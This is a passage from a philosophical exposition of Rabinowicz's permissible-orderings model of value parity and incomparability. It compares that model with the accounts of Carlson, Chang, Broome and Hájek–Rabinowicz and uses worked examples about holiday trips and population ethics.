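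The fifteen types are logical possibilities, and some may have no real examples. Rabinowicz considers a condition he calls convexity. Under this condition, if K contains an ordering with x above y and another with y above x, it must also contain one in which they are tied. This would exclude types 6 and 8.

One reason to accept it comes from how parity seems to arise. In his 2011 paper, Rabinowicz suggests that options are often on a par when they differ in several respects and more than one way of weighting those respects is justified. Suppose we score Australia 8 for wildlife and 4 for food, and South Africa 5 for wildlife and 6 for food. If wildlife has weight *w* and food has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

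Australia: 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 4*w*

South Africa: 5*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 − *w*

South Africa has the higher total with a weight of 0.3 (5.7 to 5.2), and Australia does with a weight of 0.5 (6 to 5.5). At 0.4, both totals are 5.6. Anyone who thinks 0.3 and 0.5 are reasonable weights will probably think 0.4 is too, and so allow indifference between the two countries.

If K contained only Ana's, Ben's and Dora's orderings, it would violate convexity. Nobody among them ties Australia with the bonus and plain South Africa, or plain Australia and South Africa with the bonus, even though each of these pairs is on a par. Two more orderings would put this right:

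| First added ordering | Second added ordering |
|---|---|
| South Africa + $100 | Australia + $100 |
| Australia + $100 and South Africa, tied | Australia and South Africa + $100, tied |
| Australia | South Africa |

Both keep each bonus trip above its plain version, so they leave the betterness relations unchanged.

David Braddon-Mitchell suggested analytic and continental philosophy to Rabinowicz as a counterexample to convexity. Someone who knows both traditions may prefer either one, but it seems irrational to be indifferent between them. The example is plausible, but it may depend on the everyday meaning of "indifferent", which is not caring about the difference. That would be strange in someone who knows both traditions well. In the model, indifference means only being equally ready to choose either, and a student who cares a great deal about both could be in that position when choosing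 a course. A better counterexample would involve weights with no permissible intermediates. If the only reasonable policies were to put wildlife first and use food to break ties, or to put food first and use wildlife to break ties, one could reasonably prefer either trip but never be indifferent between them.

One could also require that a gap be permissible whenever opposite preferences are. This would exclude types 6 and 7, and with convexity it would leave type 9 as the only form of parity. (Rabinowicz prints "7 and 8" here, but type 8 already permits a gap.) The rationale is that a traveller who sees that both weightings are reasonable need not adopt either. A serious drawback is that no two options could then be fully on a par. Yet it seems that an experienced drinker could be expected to have some attitude when comparing the cup of coffee with the cup of jasmine tea.

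We can test whether an ordering is transitive without knowing what else is in K, but convexity requires K to contain certain orderings if it contains certain others. Rabinowicz thinks it is often hard to say whether conditions like convexity hold generally, and he leaves all fifteen types in the table.

### Must one ever have no attitude?

Incomparability, type 15, requires a gap between the two items in every permissible ordering. Examples are easy to find among things of very different kinds. It makes no sense to prefer Mozart to the fact that it is raining in Oslo, to prefer the fact to Mozart, or to be indifferent between them. Rabinowicz argues against the view that preferring a person is really preferring some state of affairs involving that person, such as his having lived. If that view were right, he says, preferring a person to a state of affairs would not seem so absurd.

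Examples of this sort are not very informative. They resemble Chang's comparison of the number four with dreams for tastiness, where tastiness does not apply. Rabinowicz calls such things *essentially* incomparable, meaning that at least one of them is incomparable with everything else in that respect. He would say this even of Mozart as a sculptor, because Mozart was not a sculptor, although Dan Egonsson has questioned whether someone has to be a sculptor to count as a bad one.

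Two options might be incomparable even when the respect of comparison applies to both. The most promising case is a tragic dilemma like the one in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, where a mother must decide which of her two children will live. Arguably, it is as wrong for her to prefer one child's survival as to be indifferent. But the wrongness seems to be moral. Rabinowicz notes that we may have a moral duty to love neighbours who are not lovable, and similarly a mother may have a duty not to rank her children, whatever the relative value of the outcomes. As with the demon's threats, the reason for having or lacking the attitude may be the wrong kind of reason to bear on value.

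The other examples he considers are no easier to accept. We often choose without resolving the conflict between our reasons, and there is nothing wrong with that. It is much stranger to suppose that we *must* leave it unresolved, so that anyone who resolved it would be making a mistake.

A strict enough rule can produce required gaps by stipulation. Suppose a permissible ordering must follow the rule in Chang's welfare example and add nothing to it. On that rule, one state of society is better than another only if nobody is worse off in it. K then contains a single ordering, which ranks (10, 10) above both (10, 9) and (9, 10) and leaves a gap between those two. Gert's ranges could not represent this structure.

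The example also bears on a question that Rabinowicz leaves open, whether incomparable options can be *indirectly comparable*, meaning that in every permissible ordering a chain of comparisons leads from one to the other. Here (10, 9) is below (10, 10), which is above (9, 10), so anyone who accepts the rule should answer yes. As long as these are the only three options, (10, 9) and (9, 10) are interchangeable, in that each stands in the same relation to everything else, but they are not equally good. Adding a fourth state, (10, 9.5), would make them no longer interchangeable, since it is better than (10, 9) but incomparable with (9, 10). However, few people would accept the rule as a full account of what makes one society better than another, and without it permissible orderings need not leave a gap between (10, 9) and (9, 10).

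If required gaps are this rare, then calling the two trips incomparable is a strong claim. It implies that Ana is wrong to prefer South Africa, that Dora is wrong to prefer Australia, and that only Carl is right. Someone who calls the trips incomparable may mean only that a person who knows both need not have any attitude. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked why that should not be enough, and Rabinowicz replied that we don't call a thing undesirable merely because it is permissible not to desire it. This point about English usage should not carry much weight. But we can use "weakly incomparable" for the weaker claim, which is compatible with parity.

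### Relations among three options

The table covers only pairs, and some facts about K involve three options at once. Rabinowicz's example is Monet, Cézanne and Mondrian. All three may be on a par, but because Monet and Cézanne are so alike, perhaps anyone who prefers Monet to Mondrian ought to prefer Cézanne to Mondrian too. No list of the relations between pairs can express this. Consider two different sets of permissible orderings, each with two members:

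| Set | One ordering | The other ordering |
|---|---|---|
| K₁ | Monet, Cézanne, Mondrian | Mondrian, Cézanne, Monet |
| K₂ | Monet, Mondrian, Cézanne | Cézanne, Mondrian, Monet |

In both sets every pair is of type 6, because each set's second ordering reverses its first. But anyone who prefers Monet to Mondrian also prefers Cézanne to Mondrian in K₁, and Mondrian to Cézanne in K₂.

To find out how many relations there are among three options, we first need the number of ways in which a single ordering can arrange them. If there are no ties, the possibilities are:

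- no option above any other (1 way);
- one option above another, with the third unrelated to both (6 ways);
- one option above the other two, with a gap between those two (3 ways);
- two options above the third, with a gap between those two (3 ways);
- all three in a line (6 ways).

There are 19 orderings without ties. If exactly two options are tied, there are three ways to choose the pair, and the pair can be above the third option, below it or unranked relative to it, which gives 9 more. All three options are tied in one ordering, so the total is 19 + 9 + 1 = 29.

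Rabinowicz's paper gives 28 orderings of three items, which is one too few. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists 29 when ties are allowed (*A000798*) and 19 when they are not (*A001035*). For two items, *A000798* lists 4, the number of attitudes to a pair.

Any non-empty selection from the 29 arrangements could be the set of permissible ones, so there are 2²⁹ − 1 = 536,870,911 possible relations among three options, one more than twice as many as Rabinowicz thought. The four trips can be arranged in 355 ways, so there are 2³⁵⁵ − 1 possible sets K, a number with 107 digits.

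## What a single partial order leaves out

Someone could know which of the four trips are better than which others and know nothing else about K. She would know that each trip is better with its $100 bonus than without it, and that these are the only cases in which one trip is better than another. A single partial order can represent all of this, and it is much simpler than a set of rankings.

### One betterness relation, two sets

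As before, A and S are the plain trips, and A+ and S+ are the trips with the bonus. There are six ways to line up the four trips, without ties, that keep each bonus trip above its plain version:

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | A+ | A+ | S+ | S+ | S+ |
| A | S+ | S+ | A+ | A+ | S |
| S+ | A | S | A | S | A+ |
| S | S | A | S | A | A |

Suppose K contains exactly these six orderings. Ordering 1 puts both Australian trips above both South African trips, and ordering 6 does the reverse, so any Australian trip is on a par with any South African one. Suppose instead that K contains only Carl's ordering, which doesn't rank trips to one country against trips to the other. Any Australian trip is then incomparable with any South African one, but the betterness relation is the same in both cases.

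Carl's gaps are a mistake in the first case, while the preferences of Dora (ordering 1) and Ana (ordering 6) are mistakes in the second. A traveller who knew only the partial order could not tell whether she may prefer Australia.

Adding the facts about equality does not help much. Rabinowicz supposes that we know, for every pair, whether the first option is better, worse, equally good or none of these. We then know which attitudes are required. For a pair in the "none of these" group, we know only that neither a preference nor indifference is required, not which of these attitudes, if any, are permissible. Twelve of his fifteen types fall into this group. Without the facts about equality, we know even less. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that Pareto optimisation, which lists the options for which no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on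 another, does not separate equally good options from incommensurable ones.

The trips are not a special case. In 1930 Edward Szpilrajn proved that every partial order has at least one *complete extension*, meaning a ranking without ties that fills all its gaps. Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller added in 1941 that every partial order is the intersection of its complete extensions. For a finite collection of options, the reasoning is short:

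1. Take two options x and y that the partial order leaves unranked, and put x above y.
2. Transitivity now requires x, and everything above x, to be above y and everything below y. This cannot produce a circle, because a circle would need y to have been above x already.
3. Fill the remaining gaps in the same way until there are none left.
4. We could equally well have started by putting y above x, so some complete extensions have x on top and others have y on top.

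The complete extensions therefore disagree about every pair that the partial order leaves unranked, and agree about every pair that it ranks. (If some options are equally good, we can treat each group of equals as one option.) So any betterness relation is compatible with a K in which all the unranked pairs are on a par (the set of all its complete extensions) and with a K in which they are all incomparable (the set containing only the partial order itself). Inferring parity from betterness would require a further restriction on which sets of orderings can serve as K.

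### Adding labels to the pairs

An obvious repair is to keep the partial order and label each unranked pair with its type from the table of fifteen. This restores everything the model has to say about two options considered by themselves. The example of Monet, Cézanne and Mondrian has already shown that such labels cannot express a connection between preferences. They also fail to show which options may come first, as an example of Rabinowicz's illustrates. Here are two sets of three orderings each:

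| Set | One ordering | Another | A third |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | x, y, z | x, z, y | z, y, x |
| K′ | y, x, z | y, z, x | z, x, y |

In both sets, every pair is of type 6, which means that preferring either option is permissible but indifference and gaps are not. But y never comes first in K, and x never comes first in K′.

Ordinary weighing can produce a set like K. Earlier, Australia scored 8 for wildlife and 4 for food, and South Africa scored 5 and 6. Add a trip to Canada that scores 5.3 for both, and suppose that three weightings are reasonable:

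| Weight of wildlife | Australia | South Africa | Canada | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 5.3 | Australia, Canada, South Africa |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.3 | Australia, South Africa, Canada |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 5.3 | South Africa, Canada, Australia |

This is K, with Australia as x, Canada as y and South Africa as z. Canada beats each of the other trips on some weighting, so it is on a par with both. But no weighting at all ranks it first, because the better of the other two always scores at least 5.6. If Australia and Canada swapped scores, we would have K′. Every label would stay the same, but Australia would be the trip that nobody may rank first. This could affect which trips it is permissible to choose, and how each trip compares with a gamble between the other two.

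Three options have six possible rankings without gaps or ties, which form 63 non-empty sets. In 39 of these sets, all three pairs are on a par, so the 39 sets get the same labels even though they differ in which options can come first. In 12 of them, one option never comes first, while in the other 27, each option comes first in some ranking.

### How widely the orderings agree

Two items are on a par as long as at least one permissible ordering ranks the first above the second and at least one ranks the second above the first. A pair on which the permissible orderings split evenly therefore gets the same label as a pair on which all but one agree. In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) propose to record this difference. In their simplest model, the degree to which x approximates being better than y is the proportion of permissible orderings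 that rank x above y. If the proportion is close to but less than 1, x is "almost better" than y.

They illustrate the idea with a series of comparisons. It is hard to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. It is perhaps a little easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, and easier still to favour him over Schumann. He was clearly a greater genius than the mediocre Salieri of the film *Amadeus*. On their view, each comparison is closer to "better" than the one before, but Einstein is actually better only in the last.

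Among the six orderings of the trips, A is above S in three and A+ is above S in five. A partial order leaves both pairs unranked. We can recover these proportions by counting its complete extensions, as we just did, but only if all of those extensions are permissible. If only orderings 1 and 6 are permissible, A+ is above S in half of the permissible orderings, and if K contains just Ana's, Ben's and Dora's orderings, the proportion is two thirds.

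In the simplest model, permissible orderings have no ties or gaps. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that a tie might count half as much as a ranking in favour of x, and a gap perhaps not at all, but they leave this for later work.

Their main application is to a problem in population ethics. Derek Parfit asked us to imagine a population of people with excellent lives, then a much larger population with slightly less good lives, and so on until we reach an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Each step looks like an improvement, because the gain in numbers seems to outweigh the small loss in quality. If each step is an improvement and "better" is transitive, the last population is better than the first. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and thought that the last population is worse.

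Parfit's own answer was that some neighbouring populations are only "imprecisely equal", which Hájek and Rabinowicz take to mean that neither is better and they are not equally good. If only one step is between such populations and every other step is an improvement, the first population cannot be better than the last, because the population just before the exceptional step would then have to be better than the one just after it. Toby Handfield has shown that the first can be better than the last if there are two such steps. But Parfit did not explain why people mistake these steps for improvements and never for changes for the worse.

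Hájek and Rabinowicz's explanation is that the later population in such a pair is almost better. Here is a sequence of four populations, P1 to P4, with three permissible orderings:

| First ordering | Second ordering | Third ordering |
|---|---|---|
| P3 | P2 | P1 |
| P2 | P1 | P4 |
| P1 | P4 | P3 |
| P4 | P3 | P2 |

Each population after P1 is above its predecessor in two of the three orderings, but P1 is above P4 in all three. So P1 is better than P4, even though each step looks like an improvement to anyone who overlooks one ordering in three. This minority shrinks as the sequence gets longer. With n populations and n − 1 orderings built on the same pattern, each population after the first is above its predecessor in (n − 2)/(n − 1) of the orderings, which is 99 per cent when n is 101.

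To make such orderings plausible, they imagine populations that spend their lives listening to Bach, Strauss, Kenny G and a local army band. Everyone agrees that music gives way to muzak somewhere along this series, and that no number of extra listeners could compensate for this loss, but they disagree about where it happens. In the third ordering it happens between Bach and Strauss, and in the first between Kenny G and the band.

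This accounts well for the temptation to call every step an improvement. But it requires every permissible ordering to contain a threshold, a point in the sequence where a small loss in quality outweighs any gain in numbers. Hájek and Rabinowicz prove that any complete and transitive ordering that puts the last population below the first has one. Such a threshold is hard to accept in a single ranking, and it is no easier to accept because other people would put it elsewhere. If a few permissible orderings had no threshold, the last population would be only almost worse than the first, which still avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, object that the proposal avoids that conclusion only "at great cost", since a different sequence of steps leads to it from weaker and more compelling assumptions.

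### Counting orderings like jurors

Hájek and Rabinowicz compare the permissible orderings to the members of a jury. If most but not all of the jurors rank x above y, the jury should not conclude that x is better, but it can conclude that x is almost better. They suggest that the jurors might even represent the conflicting rankings within one person who feels torn.

Juries, however, can have circular majorities. Suppose three jurors rank three options, from best to worst, as xyz, yzx and zxy. Two of the three put x above y, two put y above z, and two put z above x. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, and the example of the four populations is the same paradox with a fourth option that every juror ranks just below P1. If agreement among two thirds of the jurors is enough for "almost better", then x is almost better than y, y is almost better than z, and z is almost better than x.

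Raising the required proportion only makes the circle longer. With 100 options and 100 jurors who each start at a different point in the same circular order, every option is above the next in 99 per cent of the rankings. For finite sets of orderings, no proportion below 100 per cent guarantees transitivity, which is one reason Hájek and Rabinowicz require unanimity for "better". The circles disappear if the orderings are *single-peaked*, that is, if the options lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from her favourite. They also disappear in an infinite model if "almost better" means that the orderings ranking one option above the other have a total weight of 1 but don't include every permissible ordering. But "almost better" is then transitive, so the original paradox about populations returns.

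A more basic worry is why the proportions should mean anything. One vote per juror makes sense because jurors are people with an equal say. The number of permissible orderings depends partly on which options happen to be on the list. Suppose the list contains only A and S, and that one may prefer either. Then A is above S in one ordering out of two. Add A+ to the list, and let K contain every complete ordering without ties that keeps A+ above A. There are three:

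- A+, A, S
- A+, S, A
- S, A+, A

Now A is above S in only one of the three orderings. If we had added S+ instead of A+, A would be above S in two of the three. The plain trips haven't changed, but the degree to which A approximates being better than S has gone from a half to a third, or to two thirds if we add S+ instead.

We could avoid this by giving the orderings unequal weights, as Hájek and Rabinowicz allow in a more general version of their model. Some permissible ways of balancing the relevant considerations may be more sensible than others. But it is not obvious how to find the weights. Suppose that every wildlife weight between 0.2 and 0.5 is reasonable. Australia is ahead of South Africa above 0.4, so if we spread the importance evenly over the wildlife weights, Australia is ahead in a third of cases. But we could equally well describe the weightings by the ratio of the wildlife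 weight to the food weight, which runs from 0.25 to 1. Australia is ahead when this ratio is above two thirds, so if we spread the importance evenly over the ratios, it is ahead in four ninths of cases.

Hájek and Rabinowicz choose weights that fit the comparisons we already accept, and do not claim to have an independent source for them. They cite David Lewis as a precedent. He explained statements like "if the match had been struck, it would have lit" by the similarity between possible worlds, and worked out what counts as similar from judgements about which of these statements are true. This is a fair way to show that a set of judgements is consistent, which is all they need for the populations. But we cannot use weights obtained in this way to work out how close two options are when we do not already have a view, and the exact numbers do not mean much. The same goes for an ensemble of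 reward models, where the proportions depend on which models someone decided to train.

The weights are also an addition to K, since two people could agree about which orderings are permissible but disagree about how much each ordering should count. A partial order omits the proportions, but so does a set of orderings alone, unless there is a reason to weight the orderings equally.

### Carlson's definition

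Erik Carlson thinks that betterness alone may be enough to define parity. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, does not argue that any two things really are on a par, only that if they are, we can define the relation without mentioning preferences. He begins with a notion that he also calls "almost better than", though it has nothing to do with proportions. To avoid confusion, call it "nearly better". An item x is *nearly better* than y if x is not better than y but at least one of these conditions holds:

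- everything better than x is better than y;
- everything worse than y is worse than x.

Two items are then on a par if neither is better than the other, and some third item is either better than one of them and nearly better than the other, or worse than one of them and nearly worse than the other. ("Nearly worse" is the converse of "nearly better".)

Suppose that bonuses come in steps of $100, that $900 is the largest bonus that does not make Australia better than South Africa, and that anything better than Australia with $900 is better than South Africa. Australia with $900 is then nearly better than South Africa. It is also better than Australia without a bonus, so Australia and South Africa are on a par. The idea is that we can improve one item until it is only just short of being better than the other.

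Rabinowicz replies with two examples. In the first, the only items are A+, A and S, and the only betterness relation is that A+ is better than A. Carlson's definition implies that A and S are on a par, because A+ is better than A and nearly better than S. It is nearly better than S because nothing is better than A+, so it is trivially true that everything better than A+ is better than S. But if Carl's ordering of the three trips is the only permissible one, A and S are incomparable. The second example contains only A and S, and neither is better. Carlson's definition implies that they are not on a par, since there is no third item, but it may be permissible to prefer either.

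Carlson's definition ranges over all possible bearers of the kind of value in question, not just such small collections, so there will normally be something better than A+ and something to compare both A and S with. In a rich domain, it can separate parity from incomparability. Under the rule in Chang's welfare example, one person's gain never makes up for another's loss. If there is no highest or lowest welfare level, (10, 9) and (9, 10) are not on a par by Carlson's definition, because we can improve (9, 10) to (9, 11), (9, 12) and so on forever without reaching a state better than (10, 9).

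Now suppose that 100 is the highest possible level. The state (9, 100) is better than (9, 10) but not better than (10, 9). The only way to improve (9, 100) is to raise the first person's welfare to at least 10, and the result is always better than (10, 9). So (9, 100) is nearly better than (10, 9), and Carlson's definition now implies that (10, 9) and (9, 10) are on a par. It is strange that a ceiling on welfare changes this result, since the rule for comparing the two states is the same.

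One half of Carlson's argument for the definition shows that any two items on a par satisfy it. In the main case, he starts with something better than the first item but not better than the second, and keeps improving it without making it better than the second. He assumes that some item is better than everything that is better than exactly one of the two, and that only finitely many steps lead up to it. The improvements therefore end, and the last improved item is nearly better than the second.

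The other half is harder, because Carlson has to show that two items that satisfy the definition are comparable. He relies on a strengthened form of Chang's chaining argument. Any slight improvement on the $900 trip is better than South Africa, and so comparable with it. If a small difference in one respect cannot destroy comparability, the $900 trip is also comparable with South Africa, and repeating this reasoning shows that plain Australia is too. Carlson admits that someone who believes in the trichotomy will reject the first step. He answers that the evidence for that step is unusually good, because the $900 trip becomes better than South Africa whichever respect we improve. He also admits that the argument looks like a heap paradox and that he has no other obvious way to defend this half.

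Henrik Andersson has objected that Chang's principle about small differences may beg the question, and that it leaves very little room for incomparability. The principle matters more to Carlson's definition than the richness of the domain does. The theorem about complete extensions holds for domains of any size, so even the betterness relation among all possible bearers of value is compatible with a K that contains only that one gappy ordering. Carlson needs a reason to rule out this K, and he gives the chaining argument. His definition may still be a good test in practice. If a slightly larger bonus would make Australia better than South Africa, it is hard to believe that everyone is required to have no attitude with the bonus as it is. But this is a judgement about which preferences are permissible, and the betterness relation does not contain it.

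### If gaps are never required

Rabinowicz doubts that a gap is ever required between options of the same kind. If he is right, K could not contain only Carl's ordering. No trips would be incomparable, so a partial order would not need to distinguish parity from incomparability. Some unranked pairs would still not be on a par, such as the trips with and without the free museum pass. We could handle that case by recording which options are at least as good as others, as well as which are better.

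Suppose, in the partial order's favour, that permissible orderings never contain gaps or ties. Every unranked pair is then on a par, so the partial order determines which pairs are on a par. For the four trips, it still does not determine K. K must contain ordering 1, the only one that puts A above S+, and ordering 6, the only one that puts S above A+. Each of the other four orderings may or may not be permissible, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets. Across these sets, the proportion of permissible orderings that put A+ above S ranges from a half to five sixths.

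One of the sixteen sets contains orderings 1, 2, 5 and 6. It is the right set if $100 is worth the same in either country and it would be a mistake to treat it otherwise. In that case, anyone ought to favor the same country when choosing between A+ and S+ as when choosing between A and S. Orderings 3 and 4 violate this requirement, since ordering 3 ranks A+ above S+ but S above A, and ordering 4 ranks S+ above A+ but A above S. A partial order cannot express the requirement, because the requirement links two preferences and neither is required on its own. Labels cannot express it either, since every Australian trip is still on a par with every South African one.

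The partial order would determine K under the convention that all its complete extensions are permissible. That convention would also make orderings 3 and 4 permissible, so a traveller could reverse her preference between the two countries merely because someone had added $100 to each offer.

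## What the orderings in the set can stand for

Two people can agree about which orderings are in a set and still disagree about what the orderings describe. Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, points out that we need decision rules for sets of functions to deal not only with parity but also with incomplete preferences and imprecise degrees of belief. An example with just two rankings of the trips shows how much the interpretation matters. Dora ranks Australia above South Africa, and Ana ranks them the other way around.

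| If the two rankings are | "Australia is better" is | Are the trips on a par? |
|---|---|---|
| permissible preferences | false | yes |
| sharpenings of the vague word "better" | neither true nor false | no |
| rankings by different aspects of value | true in one respect only | it depends how the aspects combine |
| hypotheses about the one correct ranking | true or false, but we don't know which | no |

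Rabinowicz holds the first view and Broome the second. The third is one reading of Sen, and the fourth is the view of people who think comparisons look hard only because we know too little. Chang's model does not fit neatly into any row.

### Aspects of value

Suppose Dora ranks by wildlife and Ana ranks by food. Both rankings can then be correct, because they use different criteria. In Sen's "intersection approach", as Rabinowicz describes it, each ordering reflects a value commitment or an aspect of the things compared, and one thing is *definitely* better than another if it ranks higher in every ordering. This is a cautious way to find comparisons that people with different commitments can accept.

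Requiring all the orderings to agree is too cautious an account of "better" if each ordering covers only one aspect. Earlier, Australia scored 8 for wildlife and 4 for food, and South Africa scored 5 and 6. If Australia's scores rise to 10 and 5.9, South Africa is still ahead on food by a tenth of a point, so the trips remain unranked, even though Australia has the higher total whenever wildlife gets more than about 2 per cent of the weight. Rabinowicz uses cars that differ in speed and comfort to make the same point, that requiring agreement among the aspects rules out any trade-off between them. The orderings therefore have to be overall rankings, in which someone has already weighed the aspects against each other.

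### Chang's legitimate utility functions

In *Making Comparisons Count*, Chang modelled parity with a class of "legitimate" utility functions. Each function gives every option a number on a common scale and represents one legitimate way of understanding the covering consideration. To compare two options, we subtract one number from the other under each function and look at the range of the differences.

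Suppose the legitimate functions are the weightings that give wildlife a weight *w* between 0.3 and 0.5. With the original scores, Australia's total minus South Africa's is 5*w* − 2, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. On Chang's definitions, Australia would be better if the whole range were above zero, and the trips would be equally good if the difference were always zero. They are on a par because the range includes both zero and other numbers.

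Gert's difficulty with the four trips does not arise here, because each range belongs to a pair of options. If a $100 bonus adds 0.1 to a trip's total under every function, Australia with the bonus is always ahead of plain Australia by exactly 0.1, so it is better. The lead of Australia with the bonus over South Africa ranges from −0.4 to 0.6, so those two trips are still on a par.

Chang's definition of parity is wider than Rabinowicz's, which requires the range to extend to both sides of zero. Her model therefore counts the trips with and without the free museum pass as on a par. Her model also cannot represent incomparability, because it gives every option a number.

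Rabinowicz's main objection is to what the functions represent. Chang does not treat their disagreement as vagueness, so if one function ranks Australia higher and another ranks South Africa higher, it is false on her view that Australia is better. But the first function represents an evaluation of Australia as better, and Rabinowicz asks how that evaluation can be legitimate if it is incorrect. Preferences avoid this problem because Dora can prefer Australia without believing that it is better.

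Chang could reply that each function is correct relative to one understanding of the covering consideration. "Better" would then mean something slightly different for each function, and this is hard to distinguish from the view that the word is vague.

### Sharpenings of a vague word

Nobody can say exactly how tall a tall man has to be. We could set the limit at 180 cm or at 183, and each choice would be a sharpening of "tall". According to *supervaluationism*, which Kit Fine set out in 1975, a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening of its vague words, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. It is neither true nor false that a man of 181 cm is tall, but it is true that he is either tall or not tall, because every sharpening makes him one or the other.

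If Dora's and Ana's rankings are sharpenings of "better", the same thing happens with the trips. It is neither true nor false that Australia is better, and likewise for South Africa. But it is true that one of them is better, because one is better on each sharpening. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (Rabinowicz 2009) shows that the small-improvement argument then no longer rules out that the plain trips are equally good. The argument needs it to be *false* that the improved trip is better than South Africa, but this can be indefinite even when the bonus definitely improves the Australian trip.

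Sugden (2009), in *On modelling vagueness*, also treats vagueness as a set of eligible rankings, and argues that each one is complete and transitive. Broome is the best-known defender of the vagueness view, most recently in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022), a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability*. He distinguishes two cases in which neither option is definitely better and they are not definitely equal. The incommensurateness is "soft" if it is merely unsettled which relation holds, and "hard" if it is definite that neither option is better and that they are not equal. Parity would be hard incommensurateness, which Broome argues does not exist.

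His original argument used what he calls the collapsing principle, which says that if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then it is true that x is better than y. Suppose that with a $100 bonus Australia is definitely on a par with South Africa, and that with a $2,000 bonus it is vague whether Australia is on a par or better.

1. With the $100 bonus, it is false that South Africa is better.
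2. Australia with $2,000 is definitely better than Australia with $100, so it is also false that South Africa is better than Australia with $2,000.
3. It is not false that Australia with $2,000 is better than South Africa.
4. By the collapsing principle, it is true that Australia with $2,000 is better than South Africa, so the case was not vague after all.

Anyone who accepts the principle therefore has to say that parity ends at an exact number of dollars, or that no bonus leaves the trips definitely on a par. Since an exact limit is hard to believe, Broome gave up definite parity. (Rabinowicz notes that this leaves open whether there could be parity that is not definite.)

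The collapsing principle is the weak point. Erik Carlson imagined two philosophers, Alf and Beth, who are alike except that only Alf has rhetorical skill. It is vague whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher, but it certainly doesn't make anyone worse. So it is false that Beth is better than Alf, and vague whether Alf is better than Beth. The principle wrongly implies that Alf is definitely better. Broome doubts that it can be vague whether a feature contributes to value.

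He does accept a counterexample from Luke Elson, who likes to spend his holidays in large countries but doesn't care about size beyond that. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is not definite that France is no better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which is true only if France is definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large.

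Broome now thinks that the principle fails in some cases but may hold in ordinary ones. Rabinowicz wants a counterexample in which the doubt is between "better" and "incommensurable", since Carlson's is between "better" and "equally good". He offers one from population ethics. Many people think that adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse if her well-being is within a certain range. If her well-being is near the top of that range, it may be vague whether adding her makes the world better, though it certainly doesn't make it worse. This will not persuade Broome, who developed his argument partly to show that there is no such range. But Elson's example is enough to show that anyone who relies on the principle needs to defend it.

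Broome also argues from gradation. As the bonus on the Australian trip grows, the trip seems to compare more and more favourably with South Africa, even before it is definitely better. Vagueness can explain this, because a larger bonus makes Australia better on more of the sharpenings. If the trips are instead definitely on a par across a range of bonuses, every bonus in that range seems to leave Australia in the same position, neither better nor worse than South Africa.

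Broome allows that a defender of hard incommensurateness could explain gradation with more theoretical apparatus, and K can provide it. Every permissible ordering that puts Australia with $100 above South Africa also puts Australia with $500 above it, and some may do so only for the $500. The comparison improves in the same way as before, with permissible orderings in place of sharpenings. We don't need to count or weight the orderings, because the group that favors Australia with $500 includes the group that favors it with $100. So gradation gives us no reason to prefer the vagueness view to Rabinowicz's.

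### When it is vague what is permissible

Rabinowicz allows that value comparisons can be vague, and in 2009 he combined vagueness with permissible orderings in a two-layer model. In the lower layer, a set K of permissible orderings determines how the options compare, as before. In the upper layer, "permissible" is itself vague, so there are several candidates for K, one for each way of making the word precise. A comparison is true if it holds for every candidate, false if it holds for none, and otherwise neither true nor false.

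Suppose that wildlife weights from 0.45 to 0.6 are clearly reasonable, and that it is vague how much lower a reasonable weight can be. With the original scores, Australia is ahead above 0.4 and South Africa is ahead below it. Here are three sharpenings of "permissible":

| Lowest permissible weight | Permissible attitudes | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | preferring Australia | Australia is better |
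| 0.40 | preferring Australia, or indifference | Australia is at least as good, but not better |
| 0.35 | preferring either, or indifference | the trips are on a par |

The claim that the trips are on a par is therefore neither true nor false, and so is the claim that Australia is better. The claim that South Africa is better is false, because no sharpening makes preferring it compulsory. The collapsing principle rules out cases like this.

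Other pairs can be definitely on a par even when the limits on permissible weights are vague. If better restaurants raise South Africa's food score from 6 to 7, the two totals are equal when wildlife has weight 0.5. South Africa is ahead at 0.45 and Australia at 0.6. Both weights are permissible on all three sharpenings, so the two countries are definitely on a par. The model shows that someone who believes in parity need not believe in exact limits, though it does not prove that parity exists.

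### One correct ranking that nobody knows

On the fourth reading, at most one of Dora's and Ana's rankings is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Forrester as a recent defender of the view that things that look incommensurable may be comparable, and look that way because of our ignorance.

A set of hypotheses and a set of permissible orderings can contain the same rankings, but we should treat them differently. A doctor's list of possible diagnoses is a set of hypotheses. Only one diagnosis is correct, further tests can shorten the list, and it makes sense to call one diagnosis 70 per cent likely. A list of acceptable treatments is more like a set of permissible orderings. Further tests may show that a treatment doesn't belong on the list, but if three are acceptable, there is no hidden fact about which one is uniquely acceptable. A program that learns one person's preferences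 from her choices treats the possible rankings as hypotheses if it assumes that she has a single ranking to discover.

The two can also be combined. Someone might be 70 per cent confident that Ana's ordering is permissible and certain that Dora's is. She is then uncertain between two versions of K. The 70 per cent is not the probability that South Africa is better, since she may be sure that it isn't.

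### How to recognise a permissible disagreement

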